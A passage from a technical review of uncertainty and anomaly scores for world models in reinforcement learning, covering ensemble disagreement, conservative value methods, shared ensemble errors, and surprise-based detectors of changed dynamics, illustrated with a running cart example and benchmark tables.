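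Disagreement can still be related to model error despite the failure under true dynamics. Lu and colleagues measured a substantial rank correlation between the two on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A score can track error well even if using it raises reward mostly by lowering value estimates. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models of these benchmarks are already very accurate, and that both problems could matter elsewhere. In their tests on camera images, they kept a disagreement penalty alongside RAVL because it improved results.

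### Conservative values without an uncertainty score

In 2021, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, had already dropped the uncertainty score and made the values themselves conservative. Their method lowers the values of state-action pairs that occur in rollouts and raises the values of those in the log. If the agent stores its values in a table, each update subtracts

β(ρ − d)/d_f,

where ρ is how often the pair occurs in rollouts, d is how often it occurs in the log, and d_f is its frequency in the mixture used for training. The constant β sets the strength.

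If half of the training data come from the log and half from these rollouts, a pair that never occurs in the log loses ρ/(0.5ρ) × β = 2β. For a standing cart, this penalty would be the same at 11 newtons, where the model is right, as at 40 newtons, where it is badly wrong, so the method discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't estimate model error.

On nine of 12 D4RL datasets, COMBO scored highest among the reinforcement learning methods compared. It was also tested on learning a different task from the one in the log. Using recordings of a robot arm trained to open a door, it learned a policy that closed the door in 98 per cent of trials, against 66 per cent for MOPO and 43 per cent for MOReL.

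Yu, Kumar and colleagues suggest that poor uncertainty estimates limited the older methods' performance. On two simulated tasks, they compared MOPO's maximum predicted variance with the measured model error and found that the variance predicted the error poorly. This is direct evidence against the score on those tasks, but it doesn't establish why COMBO earned more reward. COMBO also changes how the agent estimates values, which could increase reward even if MOPO's score were accurate. Control performance alone therefore doesn't establish whether a score detects model error well or poorly.

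*Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) hypothesizes another reason why ensembles improve control, which is that training on their predictions makes the value function smoother. If the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, a prediction error of 0.1 changes it by at most 0.1L. A smaller L makes every error less harmful, whether or not a score detects it. In the paper's experiments, agents with a single model and a directly smoothed value function outperformed agents with an ensemble. Disagreement can't account for that result, because a single model produces no ensemble disagreement.

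### Longer rollouts and a stricter alarm

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, agree that short rollouts lead to overestimated values, but they lengthen the rollouts instead of lowering the values. Over H steps, the target for the first action becomes

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H).

An error in the final value is therefore multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of the error remains after 5 steps, 53 per cent after 64 and 0.6 per cent after 512.

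NEUBAY trains 100 world models and has no penalty. It ends a rollout when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log, or when the episode ends. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, at least a quarter of the rollouts ran for 64 steps or more.

Ni and colleagues then lowered the disagreement threshold. This should keep more wrong predictions out of the training data, but the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell sharply.

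| Share of logged pairs at or below the threshold | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 80.1 |
| 99.9 per cent | 69.6 |
| 99 per cent | 45.1 |
| 90 per cent | 22.5 |

The stricter thresholds cut rollouts short, and the agents overestimated their values. The disagreement formula stayed the same throughout, yet the average score varied from 22.5 to 80.1. These benchmark results therefore can't measure how well disagreement ranks predictions by error.

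Rollout length also limits how widely the result of Sims and colleagues applies. They regard the failure under true dynamics as common to all methods that penalise uncertain dynamics. But Ni and colleagues note that MOReL uses rollouts of up to 500 steps, so it may be less vulnerable to this failure.

Penalties can still help when rollouts are long. Adding weak penalties to NEUBAY hardly changed the D4RL average, and the strongest penalty lowered it to 57.4. But on Hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. That penalty may have kept the agent away from real model errors, but it could also have reduced the remaining overestimation.

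Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, whose rollouts can last a whole episode. Long rollouts helped it most when the uncertainty penalty was strong, and could hurt when the penalty was weak. Full-length rollouts allow few edge-of-reach errors, so this pattern suggests that the penalty limits the damage from accumulated model error. The pattern doesn't establish that the penalty is highest for the least accurate predictions.

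### What benchmarks can tell the designer of a monitor

Penalizing disagreement can reduce the reward even when the disagreement correctly signals model error. Ni and colleagues showed this with two slot-machine arms and a log that contained pulls of only one, which paid out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times higher for the untried arm, as it should be. With a large penalty on disagreement, the agent always pulled the logged arm, even when the other paid more. An agent with no penalty and a memory of past payouts tried both arms and then chose the better one.

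A score that works as a training penalty may still work poorly as a run-time monitor. Penalizing harmless actions that the policy would never choose may not change the policy at all, but a monitor using the same score could raise a false alarm whenever an operator or another controller chose one of those actions. A good policy may also rarely visit the states where the score misses errors, so its high return is little evidence of how well the monitor would work there.

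Control scores are also hard to compare between papers. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, MOPO scores 44.6 in the table from Yu, Kumar and colleagues and 112.9 in the one from Sims and colleagues, which uses a later version of the datasets. The higher score doesn't mean that MOPO's penalty became better at detecting errors.

Other benchmark results would also be more informative with the two controls missing from the WIMLE experiment, a constant score and a shuffled one. Tumay and colleagues may have accidentally run something close to the constant control, since their best policy on one Hopper dataset used a density penalty that probably stayed near its maximum. If the original score beats both controls, it contains useful information about which transitions to avoid. The model might still have predicted those transitions correctly, but they lead to states whose value is overestimated, so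 the researcher would also have to replay them in the simulator and measure the error.

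## Can every model in an ensemble be wrong in the same way?

All the models in an ensemble can make the same mistake, and their disagreement then stays low however large the mistake is. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) uses simple algebra to show what disagreement can reveal about an ensemble's error.

### What disagreement proves

Let f be the average outcome in the environment, μᵢ the mean that member i predicts, and μ̄ the average of the B members' means. Each member's error has two parts:

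μᵢ − f = (μᵢ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − f).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the differences μᵢ − μ̄ add up to zero, which leaves

(μ̄ − f)² = (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − f)² − (1/B) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The squared error of the average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement. Researchers call this the ambiguity decomposition because Krogh and Vedelsby called disagreement "ambiguity". *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) points out that this form holds only for squared error.

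Suppose the cart has a second motor that runs only near 1 metre per second and adds 0.3 metres per second in a step, and the log contains no speeds near 1. The agent considers a push of 1 newton at 0.95 metres per second. The members interpolate across the gap and predict next velocities of 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99, but the real cart reaches 1.30. The members' squared errors average 0.0902 and their disagreement is 0.0002, so the squared error of the average prediction is 0.09. That is an error of 0.30, which is 21 times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

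A program can compute the disagreement from the predictions alone, but the other two terms require the true outcome. Since a squared error can't be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as their disagreement. High disagreement therefore proves that at least one member is wrong. The disagreement would still be 0.0002 if the real cart had reached 1.00 or 5.00, so a low value doesn't show that the members are right.

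High disagreement doesn't prove that the average prediction is wrong. If the true value is 1.30 and two members predict 1.10 and 1.50, they disagree widely, but their average is exactly right. In Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition, the ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, so for a given average member error, more disagreement means a better average. Disagreement works as a warning only if the members' own errors grow with it. This often happens away from the data, and Krogh and Vedelsby saw it when they trained five networks on a square wave. But they also warned that the members of a strongly biased ensemble agree even outside the training set.

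### More members, same error

A related formula shows what happens as the ensemble grows. *DICE* (2021), a paper on training diverse ensembles, attributes it to work by Ueda and Nakano from 1996. Averaged over many possible training runs,

expected squared error = bias² + (1/B) × variance + (1 − 1/B) × covariance.

The bias is the difference between the members' average prediction over all runs and the truth. The variance measures how much one member's prediction changes from run to run, and the covariance measures how much the members' predictions move together. Adding members shrinks the variance term, leaves the bias unchanged, and gives the covariance more weight.

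Lindenberg, Nordqvist and Lindahl (2020), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles*, give a simple case. Each member's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the average prediction is then

[1 + ρ(B − 1)] σ²/B.

By the ambiguity decomposition, the expected disagreement is whatever remains of σ². The table gives both as multiples of σ².

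| Correlation ρ | Squared error, 5 members | Disagreement, 5 members | Squared error, 100 members | Disagreement, 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the members' errors are independent, disagreement is much larger than the error of the average prediction. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement is much smaller than that error, and adding 95 members hardly changes this. An engineer could correct the disagreement by multiplying it by a constant, but the right constant depends on the correlation, ρ. Measuring ρ requires true outcomes, and ρ can differ from one part of the environment to another.

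In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error models share, though in a very different setting. Six language models estimated how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. Error common to all six made up 58 per cent of the total error variance. Disagreement between the models detected wrong estimates with an AUC of 0.71 for a single country and 0.87 for the difference between two countries. The second AUC is higher partly because an error that is the same for both countries cancels in the difference.

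A planner compares actions, so a shared error does no harm if it inflates the value of every action equally. The cart's error at 40 newtons doesn't cancel this way, because the model is right at 12 newtons.

### Where shared errors come from

The members usually train on the same log, so they share its gaps. Suppose the model takes the cart's load in kilograms as an input, but the cart was empty on every recorded trip. An input that is always zero doesn't affect the loss, so training never changes the weights attached to it, which keep their random starting values. In a linear model, the members' predictions for a 5-kilogram load will therefore differ by an amount that depends on those starting values and not on how the load affects the cart. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions will have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second across members, and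 if they start with 0.1, it will be 0.5.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear models with more weights than data points. The disagreement outside the data comes entirely from the starting weights, so it can be far too large or far too small. In tests with 256-member ensembles, the disagreement differed from the formula's value by a median of 1.9 per cent.

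Young also considers networks trained on a very large number of simulated problems. In one example, all the data come from region A, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In region B, the outcome matches a hidden bit nine times out of ten, but data from A never reveal that bit, so every well-trained member converges to the best available prediction for B, 50 per cent. In an experiment, the disagreement of eight-member ensembles fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. World models trained on a single log are closer to the linear case, so their disagreement need not vanish, but its size depends on how the designer set up the training.

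A hidden variable can cause shared errors inside the support too. Suppose part of the track slopes upwards, gravity pulls the cart back there with 5 newtons, and the log doesn't record the slope. The driver pushed with 5 newtons on the slope and not at all on the level, so the cart's speed never changed. Every member learns that a push of 5 newtons has no effect, but on level ground it would add 0.25 metres per second. The members agree closely because they were all trained on thousands of such pushes, and more recordings of the same driver would only make them agree more.

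The members also share a loss function. On the damp track, the wheels slip on only some pushes. If the members are trained on squared error, they will all predict the average of the outcomes with and without a slip, though no push produces that average.

Similar architectures lead to similar errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on one dataset of Californian house prices. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong between two neural networks of different depths and among three other methods, two of which combine many decision trees.

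Members that share part of their network, like those of the four-legged robot's world model, can differ even less. According to Singh, four studies from 2015 to 2021 established that such ensembles disagree too little. Sharing an image encoder creates the same problem in models trained from pixels.

### Too little capacity, and too much

When a network is too simple to represent the environment, more data makes disagreement less useful. The straight line fitted earlier to forces between −20 and 20 newtons is off by 0.12 metres per second at 12 newtons. If the ensemble members' slopes differ by 0.001 after 1,000 transitions, they will differ by about 0.0001 after 100,000. Their disagreement at 12 newtons shrinks tenfold, but the error remains 0.12 metres per second.

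In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) first trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 noise-free points from the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. The largest network fitted the curve, and its ensemble disagreed strongly outside the training range, as it should. The smaller networks could not fit all the wiggles, and their disagreement didn't show where they failed. Those errors did appear in the variance that a network learns to predict, because that variance includes the squared error of the predicted mean.

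They then used world models of different sizes to train an agent on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. The agent's learning targets came from imagined rollouts of several lengths. With small models, these targets ruined the agent's learning. Abbas and colleagues therefore gave the target from an h-step rollout a weight proportional to

exp(−(σ₁² + … + σₕ²)/τ),

where σᵢ² is the uncertainty score at step i and τ sets how sharply the weight falls. With the learned variance as the score, even a model with four hidden units helped the agent learn faster than it did without a model. With ensemble disagreement as the score, the agent did about as well early on, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the members had converged to similar wrong predictions.

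Measurements of the error support this explanation. In an ensemble of 20 networks with four hidden units each, disagreement became less correlated with the true squared error as training went on, while the learned variance became more correlated with it. The sum of the two was the best indicator of the error throughout. However, these measurements were made on Acrobot, which has no random noise. On a bumpy track, the learned variance would also include the effect of the bumps.

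Disagreement can also vanish in very large networks, through the epistemic uncertainty collapse mentioned earlier. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) proposes that this happens because a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. If each member averages m independent sub-models whose predictions have variance s², the variance between members is s²/m. The paper demonstrates the effect with random forests, which average many decision trees. Separately trained forests made more similar predictions as the number of trees per forest grew. Some of that agreement is justified, since averaging reduces errors that differ from tree to tree, but it doesn't remove errors the trees share.

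Ensemble members can also converge when the models are not very large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found the same convergence with standard architectures and datasets for graph networks, which make predictions about connected items such as traffic sensors. The members agreed even when the test data differed from the training data and errors grew. The paper attributes part of this to smoothing, which limits how far the members' predictions can differ.

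### Models that barely respond to the action

Offline data often lacks unsafe actions in the situations where they matter most. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) show how this can produce a shared error in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*. They trained a world model on overhead images of a simulated car driving past a round obstacle at constant speed, with the agent controlling only the steering. The log contains only trips without collisions, so it includes many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because most other choices would have caused a crash.

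The model learned that steering has little effect near the obstacle, although steering turns the car as much there as anywhere else. When the researchers proposed an unsafe command, the model predicted a next latent state much like those that follow safe commands, and a score comparing this prediction with the training data did not mark it as unusual.

Vakalis found a similar weakness in a different family of world models. The outcomes these models predicted for different action sequences were closer together than the real outcomes.

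Yu, Li and colleagues prove when a detector must miss such an error. Take an action from the log whose score lies γ below the alarm threshold and whose prediction error is ε₀, and change it by an amount d. Suppose the real next state moves by at least md, while the predicted one moves by at most Ld, with L smaller than m. Suppose also that the score changes by at most K for each unit by which the predicted state moves. Then the detector accepts the new action, although its prediction error is greater than E, whenever

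(E + ε₀)/(m − L) < d ≤ γ/(KL)

and d is small enough for these assumptions to hold. The right-hand limit keeps the score from rising by more than γ, so no alarm sounds. The left-hand limit makes the real and predicted states move far enough apart.

For the cart, suppose the driver always pushed with about 5 newtons at a certain speed, and the model learned that an extra newton adds 0.01 metres per second instead of the true 0.05. With ε₀ = 0, K = 1 and γ = 0.05, the model's error exceeds 0.1 once the push differs from the driver's by more than 0.1/0.04 = 2.5 newtons. The alarm cannot sound until the difference exceeds 0.05/0.01 = 5 newtons. The detector therefore accepts every push above 7.5 and up to 10 newtons, although the model's error for these pushes is more than 0.1. If the model ignored the force completely, the alarm would never sound.

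This form of the result covers scores that depend on the action only through the predicted state, such as the distance to the nearest predicted states from the training data. If the score also responds directly to the action, by up to 0.02 per newton, the alarm could sound after 0.05/(0.02 + 0.01) = 1.7 newtons, so the error is no longer certain to be missed. It could still be missed, because the proposition gives only a condition under which detection must fail.

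The paper computes its disagreement score from ten networks trained to imitate the finished world model's predictions, without any data on real outcomes. The networks therefore reproduce the world model's mistakes, which makes this a harder test for disagreement than an ensemble of separately trained world models would be. For some states, disagreement even fell as the steering moved further from the logged commands.

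To reduce the problem, the researchers changed the training of the world model. They added a term to the loss,

max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂u‖²),

where F is the predicted next latent state, u is the action and g is a target. The term penalises the model when its prediction responds too weakly to the action. In the driving task they applied it only to the 30 per cent of logged transitions with the closest neighbours, because a model that responds strongly where it has little data can make larger errors.

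They tested each score by using it to filter commands from a controller that chose them at random. In simulation, if a proposed command's score exceeded the threshold, the filter replaced the command with the sampled alternative that had the lowest score. They also tested the method on a four-legged robot, using a model trained on an hour of collision-free driving. The table gives the share of trials without a collision.

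| Score | Simulation, original model | Simulation, with the new term | Robot, original model | Robot, with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| k nearest neighbours | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Flow matching | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In simulation, the filter based on ensemble disagreement stopped the wrong commands. It performed worst even though it intervened most often, on 46 per cent of commands compared with 31 per cent for flow matching.

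The robot results for disagreement are not directly comparable with the other two rows because the disagreement filter there looked ahead over many imagined steps, while the others checked one step at a time. The paper reports 50 trials, but success rates of 0.15 and 0.75 would then mean 7.5 and 37.5 successes, so this filter was probably tested on a different number of trials. The difference between the two rates is still too large to dismiss as chance.

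A third test used a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Here the policy itself learned inside the world model, and the filter used disagreement. The new term reduced the failure rate from 11.8 to 4.7 per cent over 1,000 trials, although the arm left the task unfinished more often. Increasing g from 8 to 12 raised the failure rate to 12.8 per cent. The term makes the model respond to the action but does not specify the correct response, so a larger target can replace one error with another.

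### Why a cautious planner finds shared errors

A planner can still exploit its model when disagreement is penalized, but the penalty changes which errors it finds. Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 plans. The ensemble correctly values 940 of them at 10 and values the other 60 at 13, when they are really worth 5. The members' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 on 50 of these bad plans, and the members agree on the other ten.

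Without a penalty, the planner picks one of the 60 bad plans, and in five cases out of six the disagreement would at least warn an engineer. If the planner subtracts twice the standard deviation from each plan's score, the 50 disputed plans drop to 9, below the good ones, but the ten undisputed plans, on which the models share the same error, stay at 13. The planner will certainly choose one of these ten, although they make up only 1 per cent of all the plans, and its score will show no sign of the error.

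The penalty helps when the models share no errors, or when their shared errors make a plan look worse than it is. It would also work here if the ten plans were so unusual that the search never found them. But a stronger search considers more plans, so it is more likely to find one that every model overestimates.

Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an optimistic agent that is free to choose which ensemble member to believe can fixate on the least accurate ones. Averaging the members' predictions or penalising their disagreement protects against one bad member, but not against an error that all of them make.

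The driving filter above shows how this can happen one step at a time. Whenever it rejected a command, it searched for the alternative with the lowest disagreement, which favours commands whose consequences the networks get wrong in the same way. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a planner can prefer the wrong action even when the usual prediction measures look acceptable.

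### Can designers make the members disagree?

One remedy is randomised prior functions, which Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018. Each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trainable network and a network with fixed random weights. Training fits the sum to the logged data, but the random parts still differ outside that data. This could help with the loaded cart, because each member would start with a different prediction of the load's effect and keep it. If those predictions vary as much as the real effect plausibly could, their spread is a sensible measure of uncertainty. However, the designer has to know that range in advance. Young's formula depends on the starting scale in the same way.

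Randomised priors do not help where data are plentiful and the network is too simple. Abbas and colleagues tested them in the wiggly-curve experiment, with and without bootstrapping. Neither version showed where the small networks were wrong, since every member had to fit the same points with the same limited capacity.

A designer can also reward the members for disagreeing during training. By the ambiguity decomposition, more disagreement reduces the ensemble's error if the members stay as accurate as before, but they usually don't. Suppose training spreads the five predictions near the second motor's speed out to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Disagreement rises from 0.0002 to 0.02, but the members' average squared error rises by about the same amount, and the squared error of their average is still 0.09. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that,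 in general, it is hard to increase disagreement without affecting bias. Forced disagreement helps as a warning only if it is larger where the model is wrong, and a reward for disagreeing everywhere doesn't ensure that.

Krogh and Vedelsby suggested training the members on different subsets of the data, or mixing different types of model. When they held back 40 of 200 examples from each network, the ensemble was as accurate as when every network trained on all 200. In other experiments, holding back examples sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Different subsets of one log also share its large gaps.

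The evidence on mixing types of model is better but uneven. When Li, Sarna and Lin trained several kinds of model on small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, were only weakly correlated with those of the other models. On the house prices, even a linear regression made errors much like those of the neural networks. When Zerhoudi kept only one language model from each family, disagreement detected wrong differences between countries with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all six models. Mixed ensembles also have a drawback in planning, because a weak member can raise disagreement where the others are right.

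### Learning the error from outcomes

A designer can also measure the members' errors and learn to predict them, instead of trying to make the members disagree. The learned variance in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues is one version of this. Zerhoudi tested another, which estimates the direction of the shared error as well as its size. For each question and answer option, Zerhoudi computed how far off the six models' average was in seven countries, and subtracted that amount from the models' estimates for the other five. The mean absolute error fell from 0.194 to 0.129, while the disagreement between the models did not change. Subtracting the corrections for unrelated questions instead increased the error to 0.246.

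The correction worked because much of the error was the same in every country. The improvement was 0.123 for the third of questions where the error varied least between countries, but only 0.019 for the third where it varied most. A world model's errors at modest forces are a poor guide to its error at 40 newtons, so a correction learned from them may not work at that force.

The most direct way to fix an error caused by a gap in the data is to collect data in the gap. In Young's example with the hidden bit, more data from region A doesn't help, but five observations from region B reduce the uncertainty from 0.368 to at most 0.08. An agent that explores wherever its ensemble members disagree may never collect such data. It would ignore the gap near 1 metre per second because the five members agree there, although a density score would mark the gap as unexplored. The unrecorded slope is harder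 to discover because the members agree and the speed and force are both familiar. Only a surprise score would reveal that error, and only after the agent had pushed the cart on level ground.

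## Can the signals notice that familiar states now behave differently?

An environment can change after training. Brakes wear down, floors get wet, and a robot may have to lift a heavier load than usual. The model then mispredicts situations it used to predict well, even if its training was flawless.

When the dynamics change, a familiar state and action lead to a different outcome than in training. This is a different problem from a gap in the log, where a novel state lies outside the support and the model had no data to learn from. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) note in *Can you trust your Agent?* that tests in the training environment could reveal what an agent failed to explore or learn, but not a later change.

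### Why disagreement and density stay the same

For a given state and action, disagreement depends only on the ensemble's parameters, and a density score depends only on the log. Neither formula includes the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), so if those change, both scores stay the same for a familiar state and action. A larger ensemble or a better density estimator wouldn't help, because neither receives any information about the change.

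Suppose a worn brake pad dragged on the cart with 6 newtons throughout the recorded trips. When the cart was moving at 0.9 metres per second, a push of 8 newtons left a net force of 2 newtons, so the cart reached 1.00 metres per second on average. The five ensemble members learned this and predict 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99. Then the pad falls off, and the same push takes the cart to 1.30. The variance of the members' means is still 0.0002.

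The scores can still rise later if the change takes the cart into states outside the log. With a steady push of 8 newtons, the cart now gains 0.4 metres per second in each step instead of 0.1. On the sixth step it passes 3 metres per second, the edge of the logged range. From there the density score rises and the members will probably start to disagree, but the model has already been wrong six times. If the agent reacts by pushing less, the cart might never leave the logged range, and neither score would rise.

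### Measuring surprise

A surprise score can respond to the change because, unlike disagreement and density, it uses the observed next state s′. One version is the negative log-likelihood (including the constant ½ log 2π), which is also the loss used to train the ensemble members. Another is the standardised residual, |s′ − μ|/σ, where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation.

The ensemble's prediction for the cart has a total standard deviation of √0.0027 = 0.052, so the miss of 0.30 is 5.8 standard deviations. A normal distribution produces a miss at least that large about once in 100 million steps. The negative log-likelihood is 14.6, compared with −2.0 for an outcome of exactly 1.00.

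The two versions treat noisy places differently. On a rough stretch where the model predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect prediction has a negative log-likelihood of 0.2, as high as a miss of 2.1 standard deviations on the smoother track. A single threshold on the log-likelihood would therefore be stricter on the rough stretch, while the standardised residual adjusts for the noise.

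Small changes take longer to detect. If the pad only wears down and its drag falls by 1 newton, the cart ends each step 0.05 metres per second faster than predicted. Suppose the bumps also have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. A single step can't distinguish the change from the bumps, because bumps alone cause an error at least that large about a third of the time. But the average of 25 independent bumps has a standard error of 0.05/√25 = 0.01, so a shift of 0.05 in the average residual is five standard errors. Collecting those 25 steps takes 2.5 seconds.

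Averaging also makes errors that the model had all along stand out from the noise. If its mean prediction was already off by 0.02, the average residual over 100 steps will be four standard errors from zero even though nothing has changed. The monitor should therefore compare residuals with those from normal operation, not with zero.

Instead of choosing a fixed window, an engineer can keep a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from 1954. After each step the monitor computes

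g ← max(0, g + (s′ − μ) − k)

and raises an alarm when g passes a limit. The allowance k pulls g back towards zero in normal operation. With k = 0.025 and a limit of 0.25, a shift of 0.05 triggers the alarm after about 10 steps. The bumps alone trigger it about once in 930 steps, which for the cart means a false alarm every minute and a half. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

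### Three detectors based on prediction error

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, define an out-of-distribution situation as a severe change to the Markov decision process. Their detector, PEDM, uses a probabilistic ensemble. Each member draws several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the real next state to the closest draw:

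u = min over members m and draws k of ‖s′ − ŝ⁽ᵐ'ᵏ⁾‖².

If five members each draw 20 next velocities for the cart, the highest of the 100 draws will usually be about 1.13. An outcome of 1.30 is 0.17 away from the closest draw, while an outcome of 1.05 is very close to one. Using the minimum distance makes PEDM tolerant of noise, but it also hides small changes in any single step.

In the 2024 study, Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it to a target. Two of their five tests separate the problems. In one, the box weighed 20 times as much as in training, and in the other, it started near the table's edge. The researchers counted a warning as timely if stopping the arm then would still have prevented a dangerous drop. The table compares PEDM with the distance to the nearest recorded state.

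| Test | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Timely warnings, nearest neighbour | Timely warnings, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy box (changed dynamics) | 30 | 10 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Unusual position (novel state) | 12 | 92 per cent | 75 per cent |

The second difference is only two episodes, 11 against 9, so the heavy box is the better evidence. The difference between the two detectors on the heavy box nearly disappears under a more common test, in which Haider and colleagues labelled every time step with a heavy box as abnormal. The AUCs were then 0.76 and 0.78. Those labels include all the steps before the arm touches the box, when its weight has no effect.

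PEDM's false-positive rate with the heavy box was 56 per cent. The arm still delivered 82 of the 100 heavy boxes, so many of these alarms were probably responses to a real change that did no harm. A surprise score measures whether the model is wrong, and a policy can cope with some changes its model fails to predict.

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) monitor an agent using the DreamerV3 world model from its own training. At every step, the model predicts the next 16 observations. Once the real observations arrive, the monitor averages the absolute differences between them and the predictions. A sudden change therefore affects the score gradually, because at first it appears in only one of the 16 differences being averaged.

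In one simulation, gravity increased by 50 per cent while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees, and the prediction error rose with each later fall. In another, the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow tripled while the arm held a ball at its target. The error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, but it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the undamaged arm was fetching the ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have stopped the healthy arm.

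They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew a square path. The error peaked clearly and fell back once the quadcopter regained its balance. Throughout the flight, its vertical speed lagged behind the predictions, probably because it climbed more slowly than the simulated version. A monitor needs to subtract this kind of constant error before it averages residuals.

The third detector avoids a tuned threshold. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use DreamerV2, an earlier version of the same world model. It estimates the latent state z twice, first from the history h alone and then from the history and the new image x. The KL divergence between the two estimates is called Bayesian surprise, and it measures how far the image changed the model's estimate. The detector raises an alarm when

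KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)],

where h₀ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much better the model can estimate the latent state from the image alone than from nothing. In a familiar environment the history predicts the image well, so the left-hand side stays small. After a change the history misleads the model and the left-hand side grows. If the model can't make sense of the new image on its own, the right-hand side shrinks too.

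The new detector's false-positive rate was at most 1 per cent in every unchanged environment. RIQN, a detector from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), feeds prediction errors into a CUSUM and had false-positive rates of 17 to 43 per cent on four Atari games. The table shows the new detector's results when the physics or the effects of actions changed. The delay is measured from the first step at which the change was observable.

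| Change | AUC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped actions, grid world | 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| Higher friction, walking robot | at least 0.99 | 5.9 |
| Lower friction, walking robot | 0.96 | 17.3 |
| Higher friction, humanoid | 0.85 | 18.8 |
| Lower friction, humanoid | 0.75 | 59.8 |
| Lower damping, four-legged robot | 0.51 | 89.8 |
| Higher damping, four-legged robot | 0.51 | 112.9 |

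The score was at chance level on the four-legged robot, and RIQN did no better. There is also no threshold to adjust, so an engineer who needs faster warnings can't get them by accepting more false alarms.

### Separating faulty sensors from changed dynamics

A test that mixes several kinds of change can make disagreement look better at detecting changed dynamics than it is. An early benchmark, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), changed the physics in environments without images and corrupted the observations in image-based environments, so the kind of change varied with the kind of input.

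*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) separates sensor faults from faults in the dynamics. It simulates sensor faults by editing a finished recording. For faults in the dynamics, it changes the running simulation, because each altered outcome affects what the agent does next. Later the same year, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) used this benchmark to compare 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each.

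Disagreement had an average AUC of 0.86 and PEDM had 0.92 on three kinds of sensor fault and a stuck actuator. Disagreement can respond to a faulty sensor because the corrupted readings often look like novel states. The next table gives the AUC for altered dynamics that multiplied every change of state by up to 2.5. Only three of the environments allowed a fair test of this alteration.

| Score | LunarLander | Acrobot | Breakout |
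|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Prediction error of a single model | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| PEDM | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

In the first two environments, disagreement and density performed close to chance, as the formulas imply. They were slightly above it, presumably because the altered dynamics eventually led to some unfamiliar states. The ranking reversed on Breakout, an Atari-style game played from pixels. There the program applied the multiplication to the observations, so the change in dynamics probably also produced novel states, with inputs unlike any real game screen.

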